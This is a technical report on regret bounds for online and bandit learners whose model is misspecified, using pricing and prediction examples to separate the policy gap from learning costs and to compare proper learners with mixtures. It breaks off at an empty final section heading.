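# Regret when an online learner's model is wrong: linear loss, surrogate losses and added features

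## What does it mean for an online learner's model to be wrong?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that act and learn at the same time. Data arrive in rounds, and in each round the algorithm, or learner, must choose an action before it sees the outcome. Many learners use a model, which is a formula with adjustable parameters that predicts the outcome of each available action. The model is wrong, or misspecified, when no setting of the parameters makes the formula match the process that generates the data. More data can then help the learner find the best parameters, but the remaining mismatch may lead it to choose worse actions in every round, however long it runs.

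### Rounds, actions and feedback

The standard setting for such problems is the contextual bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner observes a context, selects an action, and then observes a reward (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*). In their running example, the learner is a doctor, the context is a patient's medical history and vital signs, the action is a treatment, and the reward is the outcome. Rewards are random, but their distribution depends only on the context x and the action a, so each pair has a fixed expected reward f(x, a), which the learner does not know.

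Contextual pricing has the same structure. In *Pricing with Contextual Elasticity and Heteroscedastic Valuation*, Xu and Wang (2024) study a seller who offers one product in each round. The seller sees the product's d features (the context) and sets a price (the action), and the customer decides whether to buy based on the features and the price. The reward is the price if the customer buys and zero otherwise.

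Suppose a seller meets two equally common types of customer and can tell them apart. One type will pay up to 4 and the other up to 10. If the seller charges the first type 4 and the second type 10, everybody buys and the seller earns an average of 7 per round. If the seller must instead charge everyone the same price, charging 4 sells to everybody and earns 4 per round, while charging 10 sells to only half the customers and earns an average of 5. Any price in between sells to that same half for less, and a price above 10 sells nothing, so the most a single price can earn is an average of 5 per round.

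After acting, a learner with full feedback sees the reward that every action would have brought, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only the reward of the action it chose. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a learner that must pick one of ten labels for each data point. Full feedback reveals the correct label, whereas bandit feedback reveals only whether the guess was right, so a wrong guess still leaves nine possible labels. The doctor gets bandit feedback, since nobody observes how the patient would have fared on a different treatment.

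Pricing falls between the two. A customer who buys at 6 would also have bought at 3, and one who declines at 6 would also have declined at 9. But a sale at 6 doesn't show whether the customer would have paid 9. In the toy example, a seller who charges everyone 4 makes a sale in every round and never learns that half the customers would have paid 10. The learner's actions determine what data it gets, so it has to use some rounds to try actions that look inferior and learn about them.

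### Policies, hypothesis classes and two ways to be wrong

A policy is a rule that maps what the learner observes in a round to an action, such as "charge the first type 4 and the second type 10" or "charge everyone 10". Each model has a corresponding policy, which is to take the action with the highest reward predicted by that model. The hypothesis class is the set of models the learner chooses from, together with their policies. The class is well specified, or realizable, if it contains the true process, and misspecified otherwise.

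Much of the theory assumes realizability. Foster and Rakhlin, for instance, assume that the learner has a class of reward functions that includes the true f. Methods that model rewards typically need this assumption and can fail without it, as *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) points out.

Suppose the seller's software contains only models in which the chance of a sale depends on the price and not on the type of customer. This class of models is misspecified, and every policy based on it charges all customers the same price. The example is artificial, but *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) uses a similar class, made up of all the models that ignore the context, to prove a lower bound on regret.

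The best policy of any kind that uses the observed context is the global optimum. The best proper policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those in the class. In the toy example the global optimum earns 7 per round and the best proper policy earns 5. The shortfall, 2 per round, is the policy gap, g. (The word "proper" comes from learning theory. A proper learner always picks a member of its class, while an improper learner may go outside it, for example by mixing the predictions of several members.)

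A model can be wrong about rewards and still recommend the right actions, so we need a second measure, the model error ε. This is the largest difference, over all contexts and actions, between the true expected reward and the prediction of the closest model in the class. Suppose the class has one model, which distinguishes the two types correctly but gives a 90 per cent chance to every sale that is really certain. At a price of 10 it predicts takings of 9 when the truth is 10, so ε is 1. It still recommends the best prices, 4 and 10, so g is zero. In the single-price class, predictions ignore the type. At a price of 10 the true takings are 0 from one type and 10 from the other, so the closest single prediction is 5 and ε is 5. For this class g is 2.

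A policy gap can also arise without context. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, give an example with two actions and a class of policies that must choose each action with probability at least c. The optimal policy always takes the better action, so the class excludes it. If the better action is better by Δ on average, the best proper policy falls short by cΔ in every round.

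### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the total amount by which a learner does worse than a benchmark. Orabona traces the idea to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. What regret measures depends on the benchmark, and there are two natural choices when the model is wrong.

Assume that contexts come from a fixed distribution, and write V(π) for the expected reward per round of a policy π. Let π⋆ be the global optimum, π° the best proper policy, and πₜ the policy that the learner follows in round t. Then, with both sums running over t = 1, …, T:

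- Regret against the global optimum = Σ [V(π⋆) − V(πₜ)]
- Regret against the best proper policy = Σ [V(π°) − V(πₜ)]

A seller who charges everyone 10 for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 2,000 by the first formula and zero by the second. Regret by the second formula can also be negative, because an improper learner that came to price by type would beat the best single price by 2 per round.

Girard and colleagues connect the two benchmarks with two lines of research. In the first, researchers assume that the expected losses belong to a known family and compare the learner with the best possible rule. In the second, they don't make this assumption and compare the learner with the best policy in a given class. Krishnamurthy's lecture notes on online learning, *Lecture 15* (2017), introduce regret as a way to relax realizability. When the class contains the global optimum, the two formulas agree.

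The most important property of either quantity is how fast it grows. Regret is linear when it grows in proportion to T, and sublinear when it grows more slowly, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. The table compares a learner whose regret grows by 2 every round with one whose regret is 10√T.

| Rounds (T) | Regret of 2T | Average per round | Regret of 10√T | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
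| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Sublinear regret against the best proper policy does not require a correct model. With full feedback, losses between 0 and 1 and a class of N hypotheses, weighted majority keeps regret over T rounds below √(2T log N), and the proof Krishnamurthy gives doesn't assume that any hypothesis is right. For 100 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. Learning is slower with bandit feedback. For A actions and a class of N reward functions that includes the true one, Foster and Rakhlin give √(AT log N) as the best possible rate of this kind, up to constants. The rate depends on the number of actions because the learner has to try them.

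Linear regret does not prove that a model is wrong, either. Orabona describes a learner that must choose a number between −1 and 1 and always picks the one that would have done best in the past. When the losses keep changing sign, this learner jumps from one end of the interval to the other and incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first. A learner that stayed at 0 would have had no loss. Since 0 was available in every round, the regret came from the method of learning.

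### Likelihood, convexity and surrogate losses

Three further ideas concern how a learner fits its model.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a seller quotes a price of 6 to ten customers and three buy. If each buys with probability s, the probability of that particular sequence of sales and refusals is s³(1 − s)⁷. This peaks at s = 0.3, where it is about 0.0022, and is less than half that at s = 0.5. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, which is a sum with one term per round. In Xu and Wang's pricing problem, a sale adds minus the log of the predicted chance of a sale, and a refusal adds minus the log of the predicted chance of a refusal, so the sum does not include the seller's revenue.

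A convex loss is easy to minimise. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The squared error (x − 3)², for example, is convex. It equals 4 at both x = 1 and x = 5, and 0 at the midpoint. Any local minimum of a smooth convex function is also a global minimum, so a learner that keeps stepping downhill, with suitable steps, approaches the lowest value. Convexity also helps when the loss changes from round to round. For convex losses with slopes no greater than L, and choices from a convex set of diameter D, Orabona shows that online gradient descent, which takes one downhill step per round, can keep regret over T rounds below DL√T. Maximising revenue does not generally give a convex loss. In the toy example, a seller who charges everyone 4 earns 4 per round. Raising the price to 4.10 loses half the customers and brings in 2.05,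 while cutting it to 3.90 brings in 3.90. Every small change lowers revenue, although a price of 10 would earn 5.

A learner minimises a surrogate loss in place of the loss that matters because the surrogate is easier to work with and minimising it is supposed to keep the other loss low. In classification, the loss that matters is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It jumps when the predicted label changes and is flat everywhere else, so its slope can't guide the learner. Foster and Rakhlin note that practitioners rarely minimise it directly and use the logistic loss instead. If the true label is y (either 1 or −1) and the learner gives it a score z, whose sign is the predicted label, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)). This is smooth and convex in z. It also exceeds 0.69 whenever the predicted label is wrong, so a learner with an average logistic loss of 0.069 mislabels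 at most one case in ten. For pricing, Xu and Wang use the negative log-likelihood as a surrogate for regret.

Xu and Wang also ran a simulation in which one method fitted a wrong model, using an enlarged set of features and a convex surrogate loss, while another fitted the right model by maximum likelihood. The method with the wrong model had much lower regret over the rounds they simulated. They suggested possible reasons but wrote that they had no rigorous analysis.

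## Why does a wrong model add a loss in every round?

A learner with a misspecified class can do worse than the global optimum for two reasons. It may not yet have found the best policy in its class, and that policy may itself be worse than the global optimum.

### Splitting the regret

In round t, the learner's expected shortfall against the global optimum is V(π⋆) − V(πₜ). Adding and subtracting the value of the best proper policy, V(π°), gives

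V(π⋆) − V(πₜ) = [V(π⋆) − V(π°)] + [V(π°) − V(πₜ)]

The first bracket is the policy gap g. It is the same in every round, because neither π⋆ nor π° depends on what the learner does. Summing over T rounds gives

Regret against the global optimum = gT + regret against the best proper policy

This identity is exact, so it holds for every learner and every T. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives the same split for a learner that limits itself to some of the available actions, such as a seller who considers only whole-number prices.

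If the learner always follows policies from its class, the last term cannot be negative, so its regret against the global optimum is at least gT. Only an improper learner, which can act outside the class, can have regret below gT.

In the example with two customer types, g is 2, so gT is 20,000 over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the seller charges everyone 4 for the first 500 rounds and 10 after that. Charging 4 earns 1 less per round than the best single price, which adds 500, so total regret is 20,500. A seller who learned ten times as fast, switching to 10 after 50 rounds, would have a regret of 20,050, which is about 2 per cent lower.

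Adding one feature, the customer's type, helps far more. The class now contains a model in which one type pays up to 4 and the other up to 10, so the best policy in the class is the global optimum and g is zero. The seller has more to learn, but even if it earned nothing for 1,000 rounds while learning, its regret would be 7,000. In harder problems no single feature makes g zero, and the learner may have to keep adding features as T grows.

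### How model error limits the policy gap

Xu and Wang note that the regret of a misspecified learner generally contains a term of order εT. Their ε measures the distance between the global optimum and the best proper policy, so it corresponds to g in this report. In this report, ε is the error in the model's predictions, which limits how large the policy gap can be but does not determine it.

Take a model whose predictions m(x, a) are all within ε of the true expected rewards f(x, a). In context x, let a⋆ be the action that is really best and â the action with the highest prediction. Then

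f(x, a⋆) ≤ m(x, a⋆) + ε ≤ m(x, â) + ε ≤ f(x, â) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that â has the highest prediction. A learner that follows the model's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest prediction, therefore loses at most 2ε per round. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove the same inequality for decisions made in sequence. The greedy policy belongs to the class, so the best proper policy is at least as good, and g is at most 2ε.

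A loss close to 2ε requires two errors in opposite directions. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the model predicts 0.49 and 0.51. The model underrates the better action and overrates the worse one, each by 0.11. The greedy learner therefore picks the worse action and loses 0.2 per round, just under the limit of 0.22. In the single-price class, ε is 5 and the limit is 10, but g is only 2.

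The bound can also be loose because ε is the largest error over all contexts. Suppose the model is off by 1 in a context that turns up in exactly 1 per cent of rounds, and is exact in all the others. Then ε is 1, and the bound allows a loss of 2 per round. But the argument applies to each context separately, so the average loss is at most 0.02. Foster and colleagues use a measure that partly accounts for how often errors occur. They square the largest error over actions in each round, average the squares over the rounds and take the square root, which gives 0.1 here. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also uses squared error. If the closest model has an average squared error of at most B, its proof replaces the true rewards with that model's predictions, which adds 2√B per round to the bound.

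All these limits concern a learner that already has a good model. Finding one from bandit feedback can cost more.

### Wrong models that recommend the right action

Suppose two actions have true expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the only model in the class predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The model error is 0.3, so the bound allows a loss of 0.6 per round. The actual loss is zero, because the model ranks the actions correctly. No model with an error of 0.3 could reverse the ranking, because the true rewards differ by 0.8 and an error of 0.3 in each prediction can reduce that difference by at most 0.6.

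A model can also pick the right action with much larger errors. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) describes two actions worth 20 and 18 and a class of models that predict 3θ and θ, where θ is a number the learner estimates. The closest model has θ = 9.5 and predicts 28.5 and 9.5, so it is off by 8.5 on both, more than four times the difference between the actions. Without noise, a least-squares fit still gives a θ between 6.7 and 18, whatever mix of actions the data come from, and any positive θ correctly ranks the first action higher.

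Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model picks the best action under every possible mix of data. They prove that two standard methods have regret of order √T on such problems, however large the model error. One method explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The other, LinUCB, takes the action with the highest plausible reward given the data so far.

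The outcome depends on how the errors are distributed across the actions. If the two actions were worth 18 and 20 instead, and the class allowed only positive values of θ, every model would recommend the worse one. The model error would be 10.5, not much more than before, but g would be 2 instead of zero.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules out such reversals. It assumes that the model's error on each action is at most a fraction ρ, less than 1, of the amount by which that action falls short of the best one. The model must be exact at the best action but can be far off on poor ones. If an action falls short by 10 and ρ is 0.5, the prediction can be up to 5 too high, which still leaves it 5 below the best. The best action therefore stays the best under the model. For linear models with ρ small enough,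 the paper proves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The model that predicts 0.6 instead of 0.9 for the best action violates it but has no policy gap. Liu and colleagues also describe linear regret as unavoidable whenever the uniform error ε is above zero, but this is a worst-case result. For a given ε, on some problems every learner has linear regret, while on others, such as the one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, a wrong model adds no loss.

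### Prices and other continuous actions

A clear gap in reward between the best action and the others protects against small model errors only when there are finitely many actions. As Wang and colleagues point out, if reward varies continuously with the action, some other action is always almost as good as the best. In pricing, for example, even a slight model error can then change the recommended price, but the loss is often small because revenue is nearly flat around its peak.

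Suppose a customer buys at price p with probability 1 − p/10, and the seller can charge anything from 1 to 9. Expected revenue is p(1 − p/10), which peaks at 2.5 when the price is 5. Any other price reduces expected revenue by (p − 5)²/10, so an error of 1 in the price loses 0.1 and an error of 0.1 loses only 0.001. Xu and Wang prove a general version for their pricing model, in which the loss in a round is at most a constant times the squared distance from the optimal price.

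If the seller's only model understates the chance of a sale by 0.1 at every price, the best price under that model is 4.50, which earns 2.475 and so loses 0.025. The model error ε is 0.9, reached at a price of 9, so the general bound allows a loss of 1.8. If the model understates the chance by 0.05 instead, ε halves to 0.45, the best price under the model is 4.75, and the loss falls to 0.00625. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, as expected if the loss is of order ε².

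This works because the model's error changes gradually with the price. In the simplest case of the condition that Wang and colleagues give, a price at distance z from the best one loses at least κz², and the model's error changes by at most Λ for each unit of price. The model predicts at least as much revenue at the recommended price as at the best one, so the true loss can't exceed the difference between the model's errors at the two prices. If the recommended price is at distance z from the best one, that difference is at most Λz. So κz² ≤ Λz, which gives z ≤ Λ/κ and a loss of at most Λ²/κ. In the example, κ and Λ are both 0.1, so the loss can be at most 0.1, and it is actually 0.025.

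The squared quantity is the slope of the error, and a small error can have a steep slope. Suppose a model understates revenue by 0.05 at every price except 6, where it overstates it by 0.06. It predicts 2.45 at a price of 5 and 2.46 at 6, so the learner charges 6 and loses 0.1 in revenue. This loss is four times the loss from the smooth model with an error of 0.9, even though the largest error here is 0.06.

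Revenue also may not be flat around the best price. In the two-type example, a model that puts the second type's limit at 10.10 instead of 10 leads the seller to charge 10.10 and lose every sale to that type.

A loss of order ε² can also arise without a flat top. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy, of the kind that developers use to fine-tune language models. Under this penalty the optimal policy spreads its probability over many actions, so a slight error in the predicted rewards shifts those probabilities slightly instead of making the policy jump from one action to another. The paper's bound for contextual bandits, measured on the penalised objective, includes a term of order ε²T from the model error.

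In pricing, the gap can fall to zero. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, ask how much revenue a seller loses by using a simple demand model that differs greatly from the true demand curve. One reason *Dynamic Pricing with Adversarially-Censored Demands* (2025) gives for choosing a linear model is that it lets prices converge to the true optimum even when demand is not linear.

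A misspecified model can still lead to the best price. If the chance of a sale at price p is e^(−p), revenue is p·e^(−p), which peaks at p = 1. The tangent to the demand curve at that price is (2 − p)/e, which gives revenue of p(2 − p)/e and also peaks at p = 1. The peaks coincide because the peak condition depends only on the level and slope of demand at that price, and the tangent matches both. At a price of 2, however, the tangent predicts no sales, though 13.5 per cent of customers would buy. The class of straight lines is therefore misspecified here but has no policy gap. Whether a learner finds the right line depends on the prices it tries.

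### When the linear part takes over

Even a loss of order ε² per round accumulates. A gap of 0.025 per round adds 250 over 10,000 rounds and 25,000 over a million. But when T is small, the loss from learning can obscure this effect.

Suppose a learner's regret against the best proper policy is 3√T and the policy gap is 0.01. Its regret against the global optimum is then 3√T + 0.01T. The two terms are equal when √T = 300, or T = 90,000.

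Researchers often judge how regret grows by plotting it against T on log-log axes. Regret proportional to T^k appears as a straight line with slope k, so a slope of 0.5 suggests √T growth and a slope of 1 suggests linear growth. If regret is the sum of a √T term and a linear term, the slope changes with T and equals 0.5 plus half the linear term's share of the total.

| Rounds (T) | 3√T | 0.01T | Total regret | Local slope |
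|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0.63 |
| 90,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 0.88 |
| 100,000,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,030,000 | 0.99 |

Someone who stopped after 10,000 rounds would see a slope of about 0.63 and might conclude that regret was sublinear. A single line fitted to the whole run would be even flatter, because it includes the earlier rounds. Smaller gaps take much longer to show. If learning adds c√T to the regret, the crossover comes at T = (c/g)², so cutting the gap g from 0.01 to 0.001 moves it from 90,000 rounds to 9 million.

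Xu and Wang estimate growth rates by fitting lines to log-log plots. They warn that their method may still have linear regret with the wrong model once T is large enough.

### Faster learning within the class

Better learning methods reduce only the part of regret that comes from learning. Girard and colleagues show how small that part can become without a correct model. In each round, their method estimates how every policy in the class would have done on the data so far, adds a penalty for uncertain estimates, and picks the policy with the best penalized estimate.

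The data come from the learner's earlier policies, so the method has to reweight the data. If the policy under study takes an action twice as often as the earlier policy did, outcomes of that action count double. The method caps these weights, because large ones make the estimates noisy.

The regret bound needs two conditions. One limits the size of the class, and any class described by a fixed number of parameters can meet it if the probabilities of actions stay away from zero. The other, a Hölderian error bound, requires policies that earn almost as much as π° to behave almost like it. For a policy π, the ratio of π°'s probability of an action to π's must have variance at most a constant times [V(π°) − V(π)]^β when actions are drawn from π, for some β between 0 and 1. As the learner gets close to the best proper policy, the ratios used as weights settle near 1 and the estimates become more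 precise.

With a fixed number of parameters and β = 1, regret against the best proper policy grows as order log²T. At a million rounds, log²T is about 191, while √T is 1,000. Regret grows faster for larger classes and smaller values of β, for example roughly as T^(1/3) for a parametric class with β = 1/2. In every round, the method has to solve an optimisation problem that is generally not convex, and Girard and colleagues leave open whether practical approximations keep the fast rate.

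None of this changes the linear term gT, and the first condition can even create a policy gap. In Girard and colleagues' example with two actions, the minimum probability c keeps probabilities away from zero but also causes the gap of cΔ. The second condition holds there with β = 1. If c is 0.05 and Δ is 0.2, g is 0.01. If the regret from learning is exactly log²T, gT overtakes it after about 8,100 rounds, compared with 90,000 when that regret is 3√T.

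## What can a wrong model cost beyond the policy gap?

Besides the policy gap g, a learner's regret includes what it accumulates while searching for the best proper policy, and a wrong model can increase this part. The learner can keep the added regret sublinear with full feedback and a convex loss, but with bandit feedback it can be linear, even when the class contains the global optimum and g is zero.

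### Committing to a single model

Suppose a learner predicts whether a customer will buy. In each round it sees the features x, announces a probability for each outcome, and then observes the outcome. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The learner's action is its prediction. It has full feedback, because the outcome determines the loss every other prediction would have had.

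If the class is well specified, maximum likelihood has an expected excess loss of order d/t after t rounds, which adds up to order d log T over T rounds. In *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021) study the case where the truth lies slightly outside the class. They measure the distance by γ, the most that the closest model's probability for any event differs from the true probability, so γ = 0.01 means that no event's probability is off by more than one percentage point. They show that, for many common models, a proper learner's regret against the best model in its class can be at least of order √(γT).

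Logistic regression, for example, models the chance of a sale as 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), where θ·x, the score, is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose there is one feature and θ can lie between 0 and 20. In 98 per cent of rounds, x is 0.05 and the customer buys. In the other 2 per cent, x is 1 and the customer refuses. Purchases raise the estimate of θ, and refusals lower it because a high θ makes the model almost certain of a sale at x = 1, and the loss on each refusal is then about θ.

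The best single value of θ is about 7.4. If refusals made up 1.5 per cent of rounds instead of 2, the best value would be about 16.5. After 1,000 rounds, the observed share of refusals is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points, so it is hard to tell these two cases apart from the data. A learner that must choose a single θ will therefore often choose one far from the best.

The underlying problem is that the loss from a refusal is steep but almost straight at high scores. At a score of 10, it rises by nearly 1 for each extra unit of score, but its curvature is only about 0.000045. With so little curvature, the best parameter is hard to tell apart from nearby ones. This hardly matters under a correct model, since a customer with a score of 10 refuses only about once in 22,000 times. If the model is wrong, such refusals can be much more common.

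If the feature vector has length at most R and the parameter vector has length at most B, no score exceeds RB. For large RB, Marsden and colleagues' lower bound for logistic regression grows as √(γRB·T) for up to roughly e^(0.85RB)/(RB)² rounds, then levels off. For RB = 20, as in the example, that is about 59,000 rounds. For RB = 40 it is about 340 billion, so the bound could keep growing throughout any realistic application.

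Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, has a similar slow phase. Linear regression largely avoids it because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, and a proper learner can keep regret to order log T even if the model is wrong. In all these cases, online gradient descent can keep the extra loss sublinear, because it always plays a member of the class and its √T bound applies.

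### Mixing predictions

An improper learner can average the predictions of several models. In the example, giving equal weight to θ = 0 and θ = 20 works better than any single θ.

| Prediction | Chance of a sale at x = 0.05 | Chance of a sale at x = 1 | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| θ = 7.4 | 0.59 | 0.9994 | 0.663 |
| θ = 20 | 0.73 | nearly 1 | 0.707 |
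| Equal mix of θ = 0 and θ = 20 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.503 |

With a single θ, the score at x = 1 is always 20 times the score at x = 0.05, so the predictions for the two kinds of customer can't be set separately. The mixture doesn't have this constraint. It predicts a sale fairly confidently at x = 0.05, yet its loss on a refusal at x = 1 is only 1.39, compared with 7.4 for the best single model.

The learner does not know in advance which models to mix. Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which Marsden and colleagues use, starts with equal weights and shrinks each model's weight exponentially as its losses accumulate. For log loss with N models, the algorithm's total loss is minus the logarithm of the models' average probability for the whole sequence of outcomes. That average is at least 1/N times the best model's probability, so the algorithm's regret, its total loss minus the best model's, is at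 most log N.

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if every model is wrong. With 100 models the limit is 4.6 for any number of rounds, whereas the bound for weighted majority grows with √T. A class with d continuous parameters has infinitely many members, but a fine grid can approximate them. The number of grid points grows like a power of T, with an exponent proportional to d, so log N becomes a term of order d log T.

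This bound depends only logarithmically on the limit RB, so the advantage of mixing is greatest when scores can be large. If γ = 0.01, d = 10 and we ignore constants, then with RB = 40 and a billion rounds, √(γRB·T) is 20,000 while d log T is about 207. With RB = 20 and 50,000 rounds, these values are 100 and about 108, so these bounds show no advantage from mixing.

Mixing also takes more computation. Known methods for approximating the full mixture run in polynomial time but are slow, so Marsden and colleagues tested a shortcut. It fits several models by maximum likelihood, each to a random two-thirds of the data, and weights their predictions by how well each fits the whole dataset.

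A better rule for choosing a single model would not solve the problem in general. Feder and Polyanskiy's *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) describes earlier results by Peter Grünwald and co-authors on one-parameter exponential families, a group of standard models that includes the Poisson. A learner that predicts with the maximum likelihood estimate each round has regret of about (c/2) log T, where c is the true variance of the outcomes divided by the variance under the closest model. If the true variance is four times as large, regret is about 2 log T instead of 0.5 log T. Every other rule for picking one member of the class has the same rate.

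Misspecification may add almost nothing to an improper learner's regret. Feder and Polyanskiy prove this for Gaussian models with an unknown mean in a bounded region. If the draws are independent, then as the number of rounds grows, the best achievable worst-case regret is the same whether the data come from the class or from any other fixed distribution. The standard Bayesian mixture does not quite achieve this regret, and their method needs added protection against extreme observations.

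Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, extend this line of work to learners that receive data one item at a time or all at once, with or without features. They find that the best worst-case regret is approximately what it would be if the truth belonged to the hypothesis class. The difficulty of learning therefore depends much more on that class than on the range of possible truths.

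If the truth is far from the class, even the benchmark, the best model in the class, loses a fixed amount per round compared with the true probabilities. A learner that can predict outside the class can use this gap to reduce its regret. The hardest truths are therefore the ones close to the class, where the gap is small.

### What mixing leaves unsolved

All these bounds compare the learner with the best single model, but the best mixture can be much better. In the example, the equal mix has an average loss of 0.503, compared with 0.663 for the best single model. The aggregating algorithm ends up near 0.663 because it weights each model by its own record, regardless of how well the models complement each other. Early on, its weights are spread over the whole range of θ, but after a million rounds almost all the weight will usually lie within about 0.5 of the best value, 7.4.

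Marsden and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the expected loss has a single, well-curved minimum, the algorithm's predictions converge to those of the best-fitting single model. They leave open how to efficiently find the best predictions among all mixtures.

Even the best mixture may fall short of the global optimum. In the example, x determines who buys, so the true process has zero loss, and the aggregating algorithm's regret against the true process eventually grows by about 0.66 per round. Vituri and Feder also study learners that may use only mixtures of the class, but they too measure regret against the best single member. Improper prediction can remove most of the extra regret from learning with a wrong model, but it may not remove the linear term gT.

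### Learning only from chosen actions

A learner with bandit feedback cannot check its predictions for actions it does not take. Much of the research on this problem concerns linear bandits, in which each action has d known features and the model predicts the action's reward as a weighted sum of them, using weights the learner has to estimate.

Suppose two actions have rewards of −1 and −0.5, and the model predicts θ for the first and 2θ for the second. The second action is better, and the model ranks it first for any positive θ, so the policy gap is zero. But the rewards are negative, so a least-squares fit gives a θ between −1 and −0.25, whatever mix of actions the data come from. The fitted model therefore ranks the first action higher, and a learner that follows it incurs regret of 0.5 per round. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that LinUCB, there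 called OFUL, can have linear regret in a problem with the same two features.

They also show that the problem affects any learner that guarantees regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the linear model is right. Suppose the model is right and there are slightly more than √T actions, all but one clearly inferior. To keep its guarantee, the learner can play inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it plays at least one of them only a few times on average. If that action's reward is then raised until it is the best action, the learner can notice the change only by playing it, which it is likely to do just as rarely as before. Its regret is then linear in T, although only one reward departs from the model.

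Using a model efficiently conflicts with guarding against its errors. A linear model saves time because it lets the learner rule out actions it has barely tried, but if the model is wrong, the learner can rule out the best action.

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing the model first. Their method samples d + 1 actions and checks whether the rewards fit a linear model. If they do, it uses LinUCB. Otherwise it ignores the features and learns about each action separately, which gives regret of order √(NT) for N actions. The test works when the errors are large and widespread. It cannot reliably detect a single unusual action, because the sample probably won't include it.

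### A hidden best action

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) measure how much regret this can add. They adapt a construction from reinforcement learning in which the best action is hidden among many others.

The construction starts with m actions whose feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly so. The m vectors can be chosen so that the inner product of any two, which measures their overlap, is at most √(8 ln m/(d − 1)) in absolute value.

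One action has a reward of L and all the others have a reward of zero. Now consider the model whose weights are L times the feature vector of the best action. It predicts exactly L for that action. For every other action it predicts L times the overlap, which is at most L√(8 ln m/(d − 1)) in size. Setting this limit equal to ε gives

L = ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln m))

With ε = 0.05, d = 10,001 and m = 1,000,000, L is about 0.48. The class contains a model that is never off by more than 0.05 and recommends the best action, so g is zero.

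But the learner has to find this model. Each inferior action yields zero, so trying one rules out only that action. Without noise, the learner needs about 500,000 trials on average. If the linear model were exact, 10,001 well-chosen trials would determine all the weights.

After T = 100,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 10 per cent chance of having found the best action, and its expected regret is at least about 45,000. If it had been given a model with an error of at most ε = 0.05 from the start, its regret would be at most 2εT, or 10,000. In general, the regret over T rounds in this construction is of order ε√d·T, up to a logarithmic factor.

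This growth is linear only while T is no larger than roughly the number of actions. In this noise-free case, the learner has no further regret once it has found the best action. The expected total need not exceed about 238,000, however many rounds there are. The bound therefore matters most when there are too many actions to try each one, for example when a website chooses which of a million articles to recommend.

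The bound's implications for pricing are less clear, because a customer's response to one price also carries information about others, so a price cannot be hidden among a million unrelated ones. The construction also needs many features. With d = 101 and ε = 0.05, L falls below 0.1 once there are more than 22 actions.

### How errors multiply

The factor √d appears because a linear model predicts the reward of an untried action by combining rewards from other actions. If each of those rewards departs from the model by up to ε, the errors can add up. Lattimore and colleagues choose the tried actions to minimize this effect, but the absolute values of the weights in the combination can still sum to as much as √(2d), so the prediction can be off by up to ε(1 + √(2d)).

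If d is 8 and ε is 0.01, a prediction can be off by 0.05, and choosing the action with the highest prediction can lose up to 0.1. Without noise, the learner can reach this level by trying about 40 actions, however many there are. Reaching a smaller loss can take far more trials. With 10,001 features, some problems require at least 134,000 trials on average to find an action within 10ε of the best. For a loss of 20ε, the same lower bound is only about 11 trials.

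Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that when test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε², so d does not multiply the ε² term. A bandit learner instead looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and the model often overestimates that action's reward.

For a fixed set of m actions with noisy rewards, a method that repeatedly fits the model and drops actions that look clearly inferior has regret at most of order √(dT log(mT)) + ε√d·T log T. The second term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when m is comparable to T.

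### Changing contexts and unknown error

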